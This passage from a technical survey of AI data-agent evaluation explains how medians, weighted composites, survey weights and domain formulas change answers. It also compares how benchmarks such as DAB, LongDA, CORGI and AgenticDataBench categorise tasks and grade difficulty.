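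People who score AI systems also have to choose between averaging ratios and pooling points. *PhoneValue-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI inspects second-hand smartphones, computes a ratio of points for each order and then averages the ratios. An order with 8 of 10 points and another with 1 of 2 would average 65%, whereas pooling the points gives 9 of 12, or 75%. The benchmark excludes items with no reference evidence from both the numerator and the denominator, but items the system left blank stay in the denominator and earn no points.

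### Medians

The median is the middle value after sorting. The open clinics have 10, 20, 30 and 60 beds, so there are two middle values, 20 and 30. SQL has standard functions for two ways of handling this:

- **Interpolation** (`percentile_cont`) calculates a position in the sorted list, 1 + 0.5(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of values. For four values this is 2.5, halfway between the second and the third, and the median is 20 + 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 25.
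- **The discrete rule** (`percentile_disc`) returns the first value that, together with those below it, covers at least half of the list. Here that is 20.

PostgreSQL has both functions but none called `median`, so an agent has to pick one:

```sql
SELECT percentile_cont(0.5) WITHIN GROUP (ORDER BY beds) AS interpolated,
       percentile_disc(0.5) WITHIN GROUP (ORDER BY beds) AS discrete
FROM clinics
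WHERE status = 'open';
```

This returns 25 and 20. SQLite has traditionally lacked a built-in median function, and a common substitute sorts the rows, skips half of them and returns the next one. With four clinics, it skips 10 and 20 and returns 30.

| Tool | Method | Median of 10, 20, 30, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | `percentile_cont(0.5)` | 25 |
| PostgreSQL | `percentile_disc(0.5)` | 20 |
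| DuckDB | `median` | 25 |
| Oracle | `MEDIAN` | 25 |
| SQLite | sort, skip half the rows, take the next | 30 |
| Python's `statistics` module | `median`, `median_low`, `median_high` | 25, 20, 30 |

ClickHouse's ordinary `median` function works from a random sample on tables of more than a few thousand rows, so two correct runs can return slightly different medians.

For the median, the two rules agree whenever the number of values is odd. Otherwise, they usually differ little on long lists and most on short lists. The gap is also wide at extreme percentiles. For the four clinics, the 90th percentile is 51 by interpolation and 60 by the discrete rule. Neither rule is better in general. Interpolation gives the usual statistical median, but the result may not appear in the data (no clinic has 25 beds), and only the discrete rule makes sense for ordered categories such as exam grades. A question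 can avoid the ambiguity by stating the rule, as in "What is the median number of beds in open clinics, taking the mean of the two middle values if there are two?"

A wrong median is also hard to trace to its cause. If an agent forgets to exclude the closed clinic, the values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60, and the median is 30. If a join repeats C1, the values are 10, 20, 30, 30 and 60, and the median is again 30. The SQLite substitute also gives 30 on the correct rows.

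An overall median can't be computed from the medians of groups. For open clinics, the interpolated median number of beds is 20 in North, 20 in South and 60 in East. The median of those three figures is 20, but the median of all four clinics is 25. An agent can compute an overall mean by weighting each district's mean by its number of clinics, but weighting doesn't work for medians. If North's two clinics had 20 beds each instead of 30 and 10, every district would keep the same median and number of clinics, yet the overall median would fall to 20. An agent that finds a table of monthly medians therefore has to return to the individual records to compute the yearly median, whereas monthly totals and counts are enough for a yearly mean.

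Sometimes the individual records are gone and only counts by band remain. Statisticians then estimate the median as

*L* + *h* × (*n*/2 − *F*) / *f*

where *L* is the lower edge of the band that contains the middle, *h* its width, *f* the number of values in it and *F* the number below it. With two clinics of up to 20 beds, one of 21 to 40 and one of 41 to 60, the middle falls at the end of the lowest band, and the estimate is 0 + 20 × (2 − 0) / 2 = 20. The formula assumes that values are spread evenly within a band, so a reference answer computed this way can differ from one computed from the records.

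Questions about change also require a choice between the change in the median and the median of the individual changes. Suppose waiting times at three clinics go from 10, 20 and 30 days to 20, 30 and 10. The median stays at 20, so the change in the median is zero. But the individual changes are +10, +10 and −20, and their median is +10. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) compares two agents at the same percentile of their scores, and explicitly warns that this is different from taking a percentile of the improvements on each task.

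### Weighted composite scores

A composite score combines several indicators into one number. Governments and international bodies use many of them. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into measurement, normalisation (putting the indicators on a common scale), weighting and aggregation. The choices made at each stage change the result.

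Suppose the health authority wants to rank its districts on open beds per 1,000 people and the mean inspection score in 2025, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| District | Beds per 1,000 | Mean score | Beds, rescaled | Score, rescaled | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.0 | 80 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| South | 2.0 | 60 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| East | 1.2 | 50 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |

Even measurement involves choices, such as how to weight an average. North's 80 is the mean of C1's 90 and C2's 70, with the two clinics weighted equally. Weighting by beds would give 85, because C1 has three times as many beds as C2.

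The rescaled columns come from min-max normalisation, which sets the lowest district to 0 and the highest to 1:

*x*′ = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

South's inspection score, for example, becomes (60 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.33. Its composite is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.73, so South leads. Other reasonable-looking calculations give other results:

| Calculation | North | South | East | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
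| Min-max, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.12 | South |
| No normalisation, same weights | 32.6 | 25.2 | 20.7 | North |
| Min-max, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.06 | North |
| Fixed ranges of 0–4 beds and 0–100 points | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.38 | South |
| Fixed ranges of 0–10 beds and 0–100 points | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.27 | North |
| Min-max, geometric mean | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | South |

Skipping normalisation puts North first because the two indicators are on such different scales. Without rescaling, one extra bed per 1,000 people counts as much as 1.5 inspection points (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so beds hardly affect the result. With min-max scaling, it counts as much as 45 points, because the districts differ by only 1 bed per 1,000 but by 30 points. An agent that multiplies the raw columns by the weights uses the stated weights but gives beds much less influence than the 0.6 weight was meant to give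 them.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If the beds have weight *w*, North's composite is 1 − *w* and South's is *w* + (1 − *w*)/3. They tie at *w* = 0.4, and North leads when *w* is lower. When nobody supplies weights, an agent might use equal ones or derive them from the data, for example with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of columns that varies most. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues caution that the combination that varies most is not necessarily the most important.

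An indicator's direction is easy to overlook. When a low value is good, the formula becomes (max − *x*) / (max − min). Suppose the agent uses residents per bed instead of beds per 1,000 people. The figures are 1,000 for North, 500 for South and 833 for East, and low is now good. If the agent doesn't reverse the scale, North scores 1.00 and South drops to 0.13. Even a correct reversal changes the result slightly, because inverting a ratio changes the spacing between the districts. East's rescaled value becomes 0.33 instead of 0.2.

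Min-max scores also depend on which districts are in the comparison. With a bed weight of 0.45, South beats North by 0.63 to 0.55. If an agent's filter leaves out East, which was never near the lead, North's inspection score stays at 1 but South's falls from 0.33 to 0, and North wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Fixed ranges avoid this and make different years comparable, but someone has to choose them. A wide range brings the districts' scores on that indicator closer together and so reduces its influence, which is why changing the bed range from 0–4 to 0–10 puts North first.

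Another common method, the z-score, subtracts an indicator's mean from each value and divides the result by the indicator's standard deviation. It gives composites of −0.02, 0.73 and −0.71, and South again ranks first. These composites depend on how the software computes a standard deviation by default. NumPy, a Python library, divides by the number of values, whereas PostgreSQL's `stddev` divides by one fewer. With only three districts, South's composite is 0.73 by NumPy's default and 0.59 by PostgreSQL's.

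Aggregation is the last stage. A weighted average lets a strength in one indicator make up fully for a weakness in another. The generalised mean, which da Silva Vieira and colleagues use as a common frame, makes this adjustable:

*M*ₚ = (Σ*w*ⱼ*x*ⱼᵖ / Σ*w*ⱼ)^(1/*p*)

Here *x*ⱼ is a rescaled indicator and *w*ⱼ is its weight. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary weighted average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which the United Nations uses in its Human Development Index. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest indicator. A district with two indicators of 0.5 has the same ordinary average as one with indicators of 1 and 0, but the second district's geometric mean is 0. Min-max scaling gives the last-placed district a 0 on each indicator, so with the geometric mean, being last on any indicator makes the whole score 0. North and East both score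 0 in the table, one because of its beds and the other because of its inspections.

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues ranked ten fictitious countries on five indicators with 17 methods. Thirteen of the other 16 methods agreed closely with the plain average, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. The two that derived their weights from the data differed most, with correlations of about 0.55. Principal component analysis ranked the country with the worst environmental figures first, because it gave those indicators negative weights. These results suggest that asking only which district leads is a lenient test, since an agent can use the wrong method and still name the right district. Asking for the score itself is a much stricter test.

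### Missing components and missing definitions

Suppose South's inspection score is missing. North and East then have rescaled scores of 1 and 0, and an agent has several options for South:

| Treatment of the missing score | South's composite |
|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 0.60 |
| Use the mean of the other districts | 0.80 |
| Drop it and rescale the remaining weight to 1 | 1.00 |
| Leave South out of the ranking | none, and North leads with 0.40 |

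The investment-research evaluation rescales by dividing the weighted sum of the remaining components by the sum of their weights. This is fair if a missing component does not apply, but it inflates the score of a district whose missing value would have been poor.

The treatment of missing values can matter more than the weights. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on interactive psychology experiments, combines three levels of performance with weights of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. The models ranked the same under three other weightings, including one that gave the third level all the weight. But averaging only over sessions with measurable behaviour, instead of over all sessions, raised one model's score from 26.4 to 48.3.

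Companies usually keep the definition of a composite score in a document or a semantic layer, and it may refer to other definitions. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation by extending earlier text-to-SQL tasks with a knowledge base whose entries depend on one another. In one example, the term "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, which in turn depends on two other quantities, IF and CPI. The benchmark hides the entry for AVS, so an agent can see which quantities the score uses but not how to combine them. To find out, it has to ask a simulated user, within a limited budget of actions.

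The equivalent in the clinic database would be a question about "priority districts", which the authority defines as those with a low access score, asked after the formula for that score has been removed. An agent that guesses equal weights would return a plausible list that could be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 17% of the full set of 600 tasks when it could choose its own actions and 8.67% in a fixed conversational format. These results reflect much more than the handling of composites, because the tasks also include vague wording, missing values and follow-up requests. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model.

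If the agent has no document to consult and no user to ask, the question must include every rule needed to compute the answer. A version of the district question with one answer would read: "For each district, compute beds in open clinics per 1,000 residents and the mean 2025 inspection score, counting each clinic once. Rescale both so that the lowest district is 0 and the highest is 1, then add them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Which district has the highest total, and what is it?" People don't normally ask questions this way, but the question could be shorter if a document contained the same rules.

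### Survey weights

In survey data, each record usually represents a different number of people, so an ordinary share is wrong even if the denominator is right. Suppose the health authority asks 100 residents of each district whether they visited a clinic last year, and 50 in North, 80 in South and 40 in East say yes. That is 170 of 300, or 56.7%. But each respondent in North represents 400 residents, each in South 100 and each in East 500. The weighted share is

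*p* = 100 × Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the number of people that respondent *i* represents and *y*ᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. This gives 48%. As with the average bed rate, the unweighted figure gives small South too much influence.

*LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which many questions need such weights. Its 505 questions draw on 17 US national surveys on subjects such as health, employment and housing. The researchers took the questions and answers from 30 official publications after checking that the public data reproduce the published results. An agent receives the raw data and the survey's documentation but not the publications. The documentation averages 263,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of two long books. Questions from the same publication come in one block, so an agent can reuse what it learns about the variables.

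One block concerns obesity among US adults and uses NHANES, a national health survey. GPT-5 answered all of it correctly. It searched the documentation for the variables that hold body mass index, age, sex and education, and found two sets of weights, one for everyone who was interviewed and one for those who were also physically examined. The examination weights are the right ones because the demographics file covers 11,933 people but the body measurements file covers only 8,860. Interview weights would have given a biased share without causing an error. GPT-5 then joined the two files, kept adults aged 20 and over with a valid body mass index, marked those at 30 or above as obese and applied the formula to each group.

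The documentation also states that, to protect privacy, the data record everyone aged 80 or over as 80, although their average age is 85. A mean age computed from the file would therefore be too low, but the median age of adults would be unaffected.

*LongDA* reports how often an answer had the requested form and how often it was correct, within 5% of the reference or within 1 unit, whichever is larger:

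| Model | Answers in valid form | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 94.7% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.3% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5% | 40.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 12.2% |

Much of GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 comes from producing an answer more often. Among answers in valid form, 79% of DeepSeek's and 76% of GPT-5's were correct, although DeepSeek may have completed mainly the easier questions. These models all date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

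Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding information in the documentation limits the agents more than reasoning does. Removing the keyword search tool cut GPT-5's score from 69.2% to 58.3%, and a higher reasoning setting didn't help. Agents scored comparatively well on a drug-use survey despite its very long documentation, probably because its files already contain many indicators combined from several raw fields, which left less to compute. This fits the view that the formula is easy once an agent knows which variables and weights to use. However, the results do not separate answers with the wrong weights from other failures. The benchmark also leaves out standard errors and confidence intervals, which require details of how the survey drew its sample.

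### Formulas from particular fields

Some measures have to be computed by a profession's own conventions, and a general definition gives the wrong result. DAB gives the example of stock volatility, which is usually the standard deviation of a share's returns. Analysts compute it from closing prices adjusted for splits and dividends. Suppose a share closes at $100 and $102, then the company splits each share into two, and it closes at $50 and $51. The raw prices show a loss of 51% on the day of the split, though the value of a shareholder's holding fell by only 2%, and the standard deviation of the three daily returns is 31%. The adjusted prices are $50, $51, $50 and $51, and the standard deviation is 2.3%. A query on the raw prices runs without an error.

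DAB's questions vary in how much of the formula they include. One asks for companies with many days on which the price range "exceeded 20% of the low price", which specifies the denominator. Another asks for the Asian index with the highest "average intraday volatility", which could mean the daily range divided by the opening price, the low or something else. Agents can get such definitions from DAB's hints, and they scored between 80% and 100% on this dataset.

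Another example is a DAB question that asks for the average log-transformed activity of a gene in different tumour types. If two patients have values of 10 and 1,000, the mean of the base-10 logarithms is 2, but the logarithm of the mean is 2.70. The question writers also had to exclude invalid values, and in other data an agent would have to decide how to handle zeros, which have no logarithm.

Two of the three questions about patents use an exponential moving average, which gives recent years more weight:

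*E*ₜ = *αx*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*E*ₜ₋₁

Here *x*ₜ is the number of filings in year *t*, *E*ₜ is the smoothed average and *α* is the smoothing factor, which the questions set at 0.2 or 0.1. The answer also depends on the starting value and the treatment of years without filings. With filings of 10, 20 and 40 and a factor of 0.2, the average in the third year is 17.6 if the series starts from the first year's value and 12.5 if it starts from zero. If a technology has 10 filings in 2020, none in 2021 and 40 in 2022, the 2022 average is 14.4 when 2021 counts as zero. A query that groups filings by year returns no row for 2021, so an agent that applies the formula only to the returned rows gets 16.

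The agents failed all the patent questions, but this is only weak evidence that they struggle with moving averages, because the question about who cites the University of California's patents doesn't use one.

### Results for each kind of statistic

Few benchmarks publish separate scores by type of calculation. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) gives the clearest breakdown, sorting questions into lookups, counts, sums, averages, subtractions and correlations. Accuracy fell as the tables grew from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, most visibly on averages and subtractions. But the models were small, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, and had to calculate the answers from tables in the prompt. A data agent has the database do this arithmetic, so these results are weak evidence of where an agent would fail.

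Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, study a setting closer to that of a data agent. They wrote 900 questions about the database of the software company DevRev and rated each from 0 to 5 on whether it needs a derived metric, such as a ratio or a difference. They gave three existing systems hints about the kinds of step each question required. Accuracy on questions in a "statistical" category rose by 34, 13 and 17 percentage points for the three systems, close to the gains of 34, 14 and 13 points over all questions. These results give no sign that statistical questions are a special obstacle, but they measure improvement, not accuracy itself, and the category mixes different statistics.

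DAB reports scores by dataset, and LongDA reports them by survey and by whether the answer is one number or a list. DAB's closest measure of wrong formulas is its analysis of failed runs, in which a language model attributed 31% of wrong answers to a plan that could not have produced the right one. A newer model attributed 42% to such plans. This category includes all planning mistakes, such as choosing the wrong average or forgetting a step.

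There is even less evidence on medians and composites. None of DAB's 104 questions asks for either, and Wolff and Hulsebos have no category for them. LongDA probably includes some medians, because one of its sources is the Census Bureau's income report, which centres on median household income. However, LongDA doesn't score them separately. No published result shows how often agents use the discrete median rule when the reference uses interpolation, or how often they fail to normalise before applying weights.

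## How tasks are sorted into categories

Labeling questions by category helps benchmark builders check coverage, meaning the range of work the questions involve, while they are writing the benchmark. After testing, the labels help diagnose an agent's failures. An agent that answers 70% of questions correctly might fail a few of every kind, or it might fail almost every question that needs a join, in which case its developers would know what to fix.

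A benchmark can cover medians with one question, but a single result is little evidence of how well an agent computes them. Diagnosing why an agent fails takes many questions in each category, and categories that separate one cause of failure from another.

### By operation

The simplest scheme labels each question with one operation. Wolff and Hulsebos used it in their test of small models, with labels such as lookup, count, sum and average. In the clinic database, "How many beds does C1 have?" would be a lookup and "How many clinics are open?" a count. But "What share of beds in open clinics is in North?" needs a filter, two sums and a division, so no single label fits.

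Varadharajan and colleagues let labels overlap in their 900 questions about DevRev's database. They use eight analytical categories:

| Category | What the question involves | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | a summary of many records, such as a total | 900 |
| Relationship/Network | links between different kinds of record, such as accounts and sales | 719 |
| Classification/Grouping | results for each of several groups | 705 |
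| Date/Time | a period, a time difference or date arithmetic | 594 |
| Ranking/Top N | the highest or lowest items on some measure | 323 |
| Statistical | a median, percentile, standard deviation or growth rate | 292 |
| Comparison | a contrast between two groups, periods or measures | 205 |
| Geographic | a filter or grouping by place | 1 |

The label counts add up to 3,739, or about 4.2 per question. "Derived metric" is part of a separate score for depth of reasoning, not one of the eight labels, so a plain total and a ratio of two rates can both be labeled Aggregation.

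A language model chose the categories before it wrote the questions. It planned six questions at a time. All six had to involve aggregation, and at least five had to involve relationships, four grouping, three dates, and two each ranking, statistics and comparison. The number of questions in each category therefore reflects these quotas more than what people ask about such data. Some categories still fall short of their quotas. Comparison, for example, should cover at least a third of the questions but covers 23%, so some labels or questions evidently changed later.

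The breakdown did help show where one ability matters. The agent that Varadharajan and colleagues built can fetch more table descriptions when a query fails because one is missing. Without this ability, its accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points overall and by 11.4 points on relationship questions, which link several kinds of record. That is a net loss of about 77 correct answers overall and 82 on relationship questions, so the agent must have gained about five on the remaining 181 questions. The ability evidently helps with relationship questions and hardly at all with others.

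In the experiment with hints, described earlier, gains were similar across categories. One of the three systems, APEX-SQL, gained between 12 and 15 points in each of six categories. This is unsurprising because the categories largely consist of the same questions. At least 524 of the 900 questions have both the relationship and grouping labels.

### By skill

Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticDataBench*, took their labels from solutions that people had written for real problems. They define a skill as a pattern of work on data that recurs across tasks, such as "Handling Missing Data". They built their list in four steps:

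1. They collected 6,510 data-science questions with solutions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They kept only solutions that the asker had accepted or that had a score above 3.
2. A language model split each solution into steps and described the skill behind each one. This produced 29,602 descriptions, many of them near-duplicates.
3. Software grouped descriptions with similar meanings. A language model then divided each group into distinct skills, the software merged synonyms, and the process repeated until the list was short enough.
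4. Data scientists reviewed the result, which has 433 skills.

Each skill belongs to one of seven categories: data format handling, preprocessing, manipulation, analysis, modelling, visualization, and cross-stage skills such as error handling. *Data Agent* (2025) proposed a similar test a year earlier, in which each skill also has an importance score and a tester draws a set of skills to suit a particular setting.

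Sun and colleagues used the skills to choose from 600 tasks that staff at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, had supplied from their work. Many of the tasks were alike. The researchers repeatedly picked the task that added the most skills not yet on the list. Suppose one task needs a join, a filter and a share, another needs a join and a filter, and a third needs a median. The method picks the first task, then the third, and skips the second because it adds no new skills.

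This left 102 tasks, which cover 155 of the 433 skills. To cover the other skills, a language model wrote tasks about public datasets based on sampled sequences of skills, and experts revised the tasks and wrote the solutions. The finished benchmark has 344 tasks with an average of 23.5 skills each.

Sun and colleagues report that earlier benchmarks cover between 51 and 281 skills. The comparison favours their benchmark because they wrote its tasks to cover their own list of skills. The list also reflects what programmers ask for help with online, so it is unlikely to include company-specific rules, such as counting cancelled orders as booked, which cause many of the errors described earlier.

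For diagnosis, a language model compares each agent's program with the reference solution and scores every skill the task needs. Across all agents, the lowest-scoring skills were "Data Alignment & Merging", "Histogram Creation and Manipulation" and "Text Processing and Cleaning". Of the seven categories, data analysis had the most failures, while agents generally did well on file formats.

The DA-Agent harness, which stops any step after one minute, did badly in the "Model Training and Inference" category with all three language models that Sun and colleagues tried. The time limit could cut off training on large tables, and the agents then fell back on simpler statistical models. An overall score would not have shown this weakness, and a developer might have blamed the language model instead of the harness.

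Other low scores are harder to interpret. On tourism data, the weakest skill was "Ranking and Top N Logic", which scored 0.20 out of 1. Sorting a list and taking the first few rows is easy for a database, but ranking usually comes late in a task, so the score may reflect earlier mistakes in the figures being ranked.

### By obstacle in the data

DAB's labels describe what makes the data hard to use. Besides needing several databases, as all the questions do, a question can involve mismatched join keys, facts in free text or outside knowledge. Ma and colleagues list which questions have which property, and the combinations are as follows:

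| Obstacles besides several databases | Questions |
|---|---|
| mismatched keys, text and outside knowledge | 40 |
| mismatched keys and text | 19 |
| text and outside knowledge | 17 |
| text only | 11 |
| mismatched keys only | 10 |
| mismatched keys and outside knowledge | 7 |
| outside knowledge only | 0 |

No question isolates outside knowledge, so DAB cannot show how much harder it makes a question on its own. DAB's scores by dataset do allow a comparison for mismatched keys, because this property applies either to every question in a dataset or to none. Nine datasets have it and eight do not:

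| Agent | Average on datasets with mismatched keys | Average on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 50% |

All three agents did better on datasets with damaged keys. Damage cannot make a join easier, so the difference must come from something else. The datasets with intact keys include `patents`, on which every agent scored zero. A fair test would ask an agent the same question twice, once with intact keys and once with damaged ones, but DAB's published experiments leave the damage in place in every run.

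### By kind of question

Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Bain vs. Agent McKinsey*, present CORGI, a benchmark about ten simulated businesses that resemble companies such as Airbnb and Lululemon. It sorts questions by what the person wants to know. The clinic database could prompt all four types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | "What was the mean inspection score in 2025?" |
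| Explanatory | "Why did C1's score rise?" |
| Predictive | "What will C1 score next year?" |
| Recommendational | "Where should we open the next clinic?" |

A language model drafted questions for each type, and the researchers revised them. Each question belongs to only one type, which is easy to identify because the wording usually makes it clear.

On CORGI, an average of 67.8% of the SQL queries that models wrote for explanatory questions ran successfully, along with 57.4% for predictive questions and 74.5% for recommendational ones. A query counts as successful if it runs, whether or not it leads to a right answer. Li, Tao and colleagues compare these rates with 88.0% on BIRD and conclude that CORGI is about 21% more difficult. But the comparison leaves out CORGI's descriptive questions, the only type that resembles most of BIRD.

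Two language models also marked the answers from 0 to 5. Averaged over the three models tested, the marks were:

| Judge | Explanatory | Predictive | Recommendational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.17 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o | 3.83 | 3.67 | 3.54 |

Recommendations had the highest share of working queries and the lowest marks, which suggests that retrieving data was not the main difficulty. The gap in marks depends on the judge and the criteria. The judges marked every answer on structure, use of data and insight, and recommendations also on practicality, fit with the business's purpose and compliance. On the three shared criteria alone, the Gemini judge gave recommendations 3.23, slightly more than explanations, while GPT-4o gave them 3.67, less than its 3.83 for explanations. The answers came from GPT-4o and two small Gemini models, all far behind current models.

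Hex labels ten of DataBench's 100 tasks as "traps", in addition to classifying them as question-answering or open-ended. In a trap, an obvious and plausible answer is wrong. Models averaged 54% on traps, compared with 75% and 66% on the two main types. One trap asks for a list of customers to chase for payment on a day when two billing systems disagree about who owes money. The obvious answer is to call every customer the systems disagree about, but a separate cash ledger shows that most of them have already paid. Claude Opus 5 was the only model to pass this task.

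The trap label depends on the data and on the builders' guess about how a model would go wrong, so nobody could assign it from the question's wording. This makes it more useful than CORGI's types for finding weaknesses in judgment, but it also makes a low average score on traps partly a result of how Hex designed them.

### By form of answer

*FDABench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts its 2,007 tasks by the type of answer the agent must give. There are 668 reports, 579 single-choice questions and 760 multiple-choice questions, which can have several correct options. The tasks combine databases with other sources such as documents and web pages. An answer to a choice question counts only if it matches the key exactly. A report earns marks for SQL accuracy, use of outside sources, reasoning and completeness, all weighted equally.

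Models ranked differently on choice questions and reports. In one simple harness, GPT-5 answered 54% of the choice questions correctly and CodeStral, a model specialised in programming, answered 26%. On reports, CodeStral scored 0.67 out of 1 and GPT-5 0.45. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning ability helps with discrete choices and that training on code helps with structured reports. The scoring could also explain part of the reversal, because a language model decides most of a report's score, whereas choice questions have a fixed answer key.

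Choice questions also show the agent the right answer among the options. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time on a single-choice question, but only one time in 15 if any combination of options can be correct. Scores on the two kinds of choice question are therefore not directly comparable.

### One question under every scheme

The fully worded question about districts' composite scores, which combines beds per 1,000 residents with 2025 inspection scores, shows how much the schemes differ. These are the labels it would probably get:

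| Scheme | Labels | What the labels miss |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per question | none fits | the combination of sums, averages and divisions |
| DevRev's eight categories | Aggregation, Relationship/Network, Classification/Grouping, Date/Time, Ranking/Top N, Geographic | the rescaling and the weights |
| AgenticDataBench's skills | "Data Alignment & Merging", "Reshaping and Aggregation", "Normalization and Percentile Calculations", "Ranking and Top N Logic", among others | the choice of denominator |
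| DAB's properties | none, since the data sit in one database with matching keys and the question states the formula | the whole calculation |
| CORGI's types | Descriptive | the whole calculation |
| Hex's types | Question-answering | the whole calculation |
| FDABench's forms | none as worded, or single-choice if it listed the districts as options | the whole calculation |

If an agent skips the rescaling and answers North instead of South, only the skill labels include the step it missed. Yet this question would probably be harder for an agent than most others with the same CORGI or Hex label.

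Small changes to the item change its labels. If the health authority kept the formula in a memo, the question would gain DAB's label for outside knowledge. If the clinics' districts appeared only in notes, it would gain the label for facts in text. The question "Which district should get more money?" might need the same calculation, but it would be recommendational in CORGI and open-ended in DataBench.

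### Limits of scores by category

Exclusive labels make category totals easy to add up, but they require some arbitrary choices. AgenticDataBench places "Entity Mapping and Matching" under analysis and "Data Alignment & Merging" under manipulation, although repairing a mismatched join key involves both. Overlapping labels avoid this choice, but a single failure then lowers the scores in several categories. If an agent omitted the filter for open clinics in the composite question, its score would fall in six of DevRev's categories, including Date/Time, even though it handled the date correctly.

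Many labels also come from a language model, and these are least reliable when they concern the cause of a failure. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 sort failed runs by cause. One of the researchers checked 30 of its labels and agreed fully with 20, partly with 3 and not at all with 7. When GPT-5.4 sorted the same runs, the share blamed on a wrong plan rose from 31% to 42%, and the share blamed on faulty implementation fell from 57% to 44%. Cohen's kappa between the two models was 0.42 to 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The order of the causes stayed the same, but a developer deciding whether to work on planning or coding would get different guidance from the two sets of labels.

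Sun and colleagues argue that their skill scores are valid because they broadly agree with the agents' accuracy on whole tasks. However, the language model that scores the skills is also given the task's score and aligns the skill scores with it, which produces some of this agreement.

The most common problem is that categories contain too few questions. If an agent can correctly answer 60% of all possible questions of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains ten of them, the agent has about a one in six chance of getting four or fewer right, and the same chance of getting eight or more right. Two agents that can each correctly answer half of such questions will differ by 20 percentage points or more on about half of all ten-question tests.

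A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed score, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For an observed score of 60%, it gives:

| Questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 50 | 46% to 72% |
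| 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

Hex's trap category has only ten questions. The 54% average pass rate covers 32 combinations of model and effort setting, but all 32 faced the same ten questions, so it is less reliable than it looks. Without the trap about unpaid bills, which only Opus 5 passed, the average would rise to about 59%. Repeated runs have the same limitation. Ma and colleagues ran each agent five times on every DAB question, but the dataset `deps_dev_v1` has only two questions. Gemini scored 50% there because it answered one correctly in every run and the other in none.

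DevRev's nearest equivalent to a category for derived indicators is the 26 questions with the top mark for "derived metric". Varadharajan and colleagues' agent answered 22 of these correctly (84.6%), compared with 91.7% of questions overall. The difference could easily be chance, because the confidence interval for 22 out of 26 runs from 66% to 94%.

Fine-grained schemes will also make some categories look weak by chance. If a researcher tested 400 skills at the usual 5% threshold, about 20 would appear unusual even if the agent were equally good at all of them. Sun and colleagues drop any skill that an agent used fewer than three times, which removes only the most extreme cases.

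Reliably comparing an agent's accuracy between categories takes many questions. Suppose its true accuracy is 55% on one category and 65% on another. A benchmark would need about 370 separate questions in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. FDABench has enough questions for each of its three answer forms, but DAB has only 104 questions in total.

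## How difficulty is graded

A difficulty grade predicts how often agents will fail a question. Grades can show whether an agent that answers 60% of questions correctly can handle hard ones or gets most of its score from easy ones. They also help benchmark builders balance easy and hard questions while writing a set. Builders base grades on the reference query, human ratings, the steps and sources a question needs, or how often agents fail it in tests. They can also design a question to have a given difficulty.

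### Counting the parts of the reference query

Spider's scoring script grades each question from its reference query alone, using three counts:

- **Clauses:** one point each for `WHERE`, `GROUP BY`, `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT`, and one for every join, `OR` and `LIKE`.
- **Nesting:** one point for every query inside another query, and for every `UNION`, `INTERSECT` or `EXCEPT`, which combine the results of two queries.
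- **Repeats:** one point each for having more than one aggregate, selected column, filter condition or grouping column.

| Grade | Clauses | Nesting | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0–1 | 0 | 1–2 |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Hard | 0–2 | 0 | 3–4 |
| Hard | 3 | 0 | 0–2 |
| Hard | 0–1 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra hard | any other combination | | |

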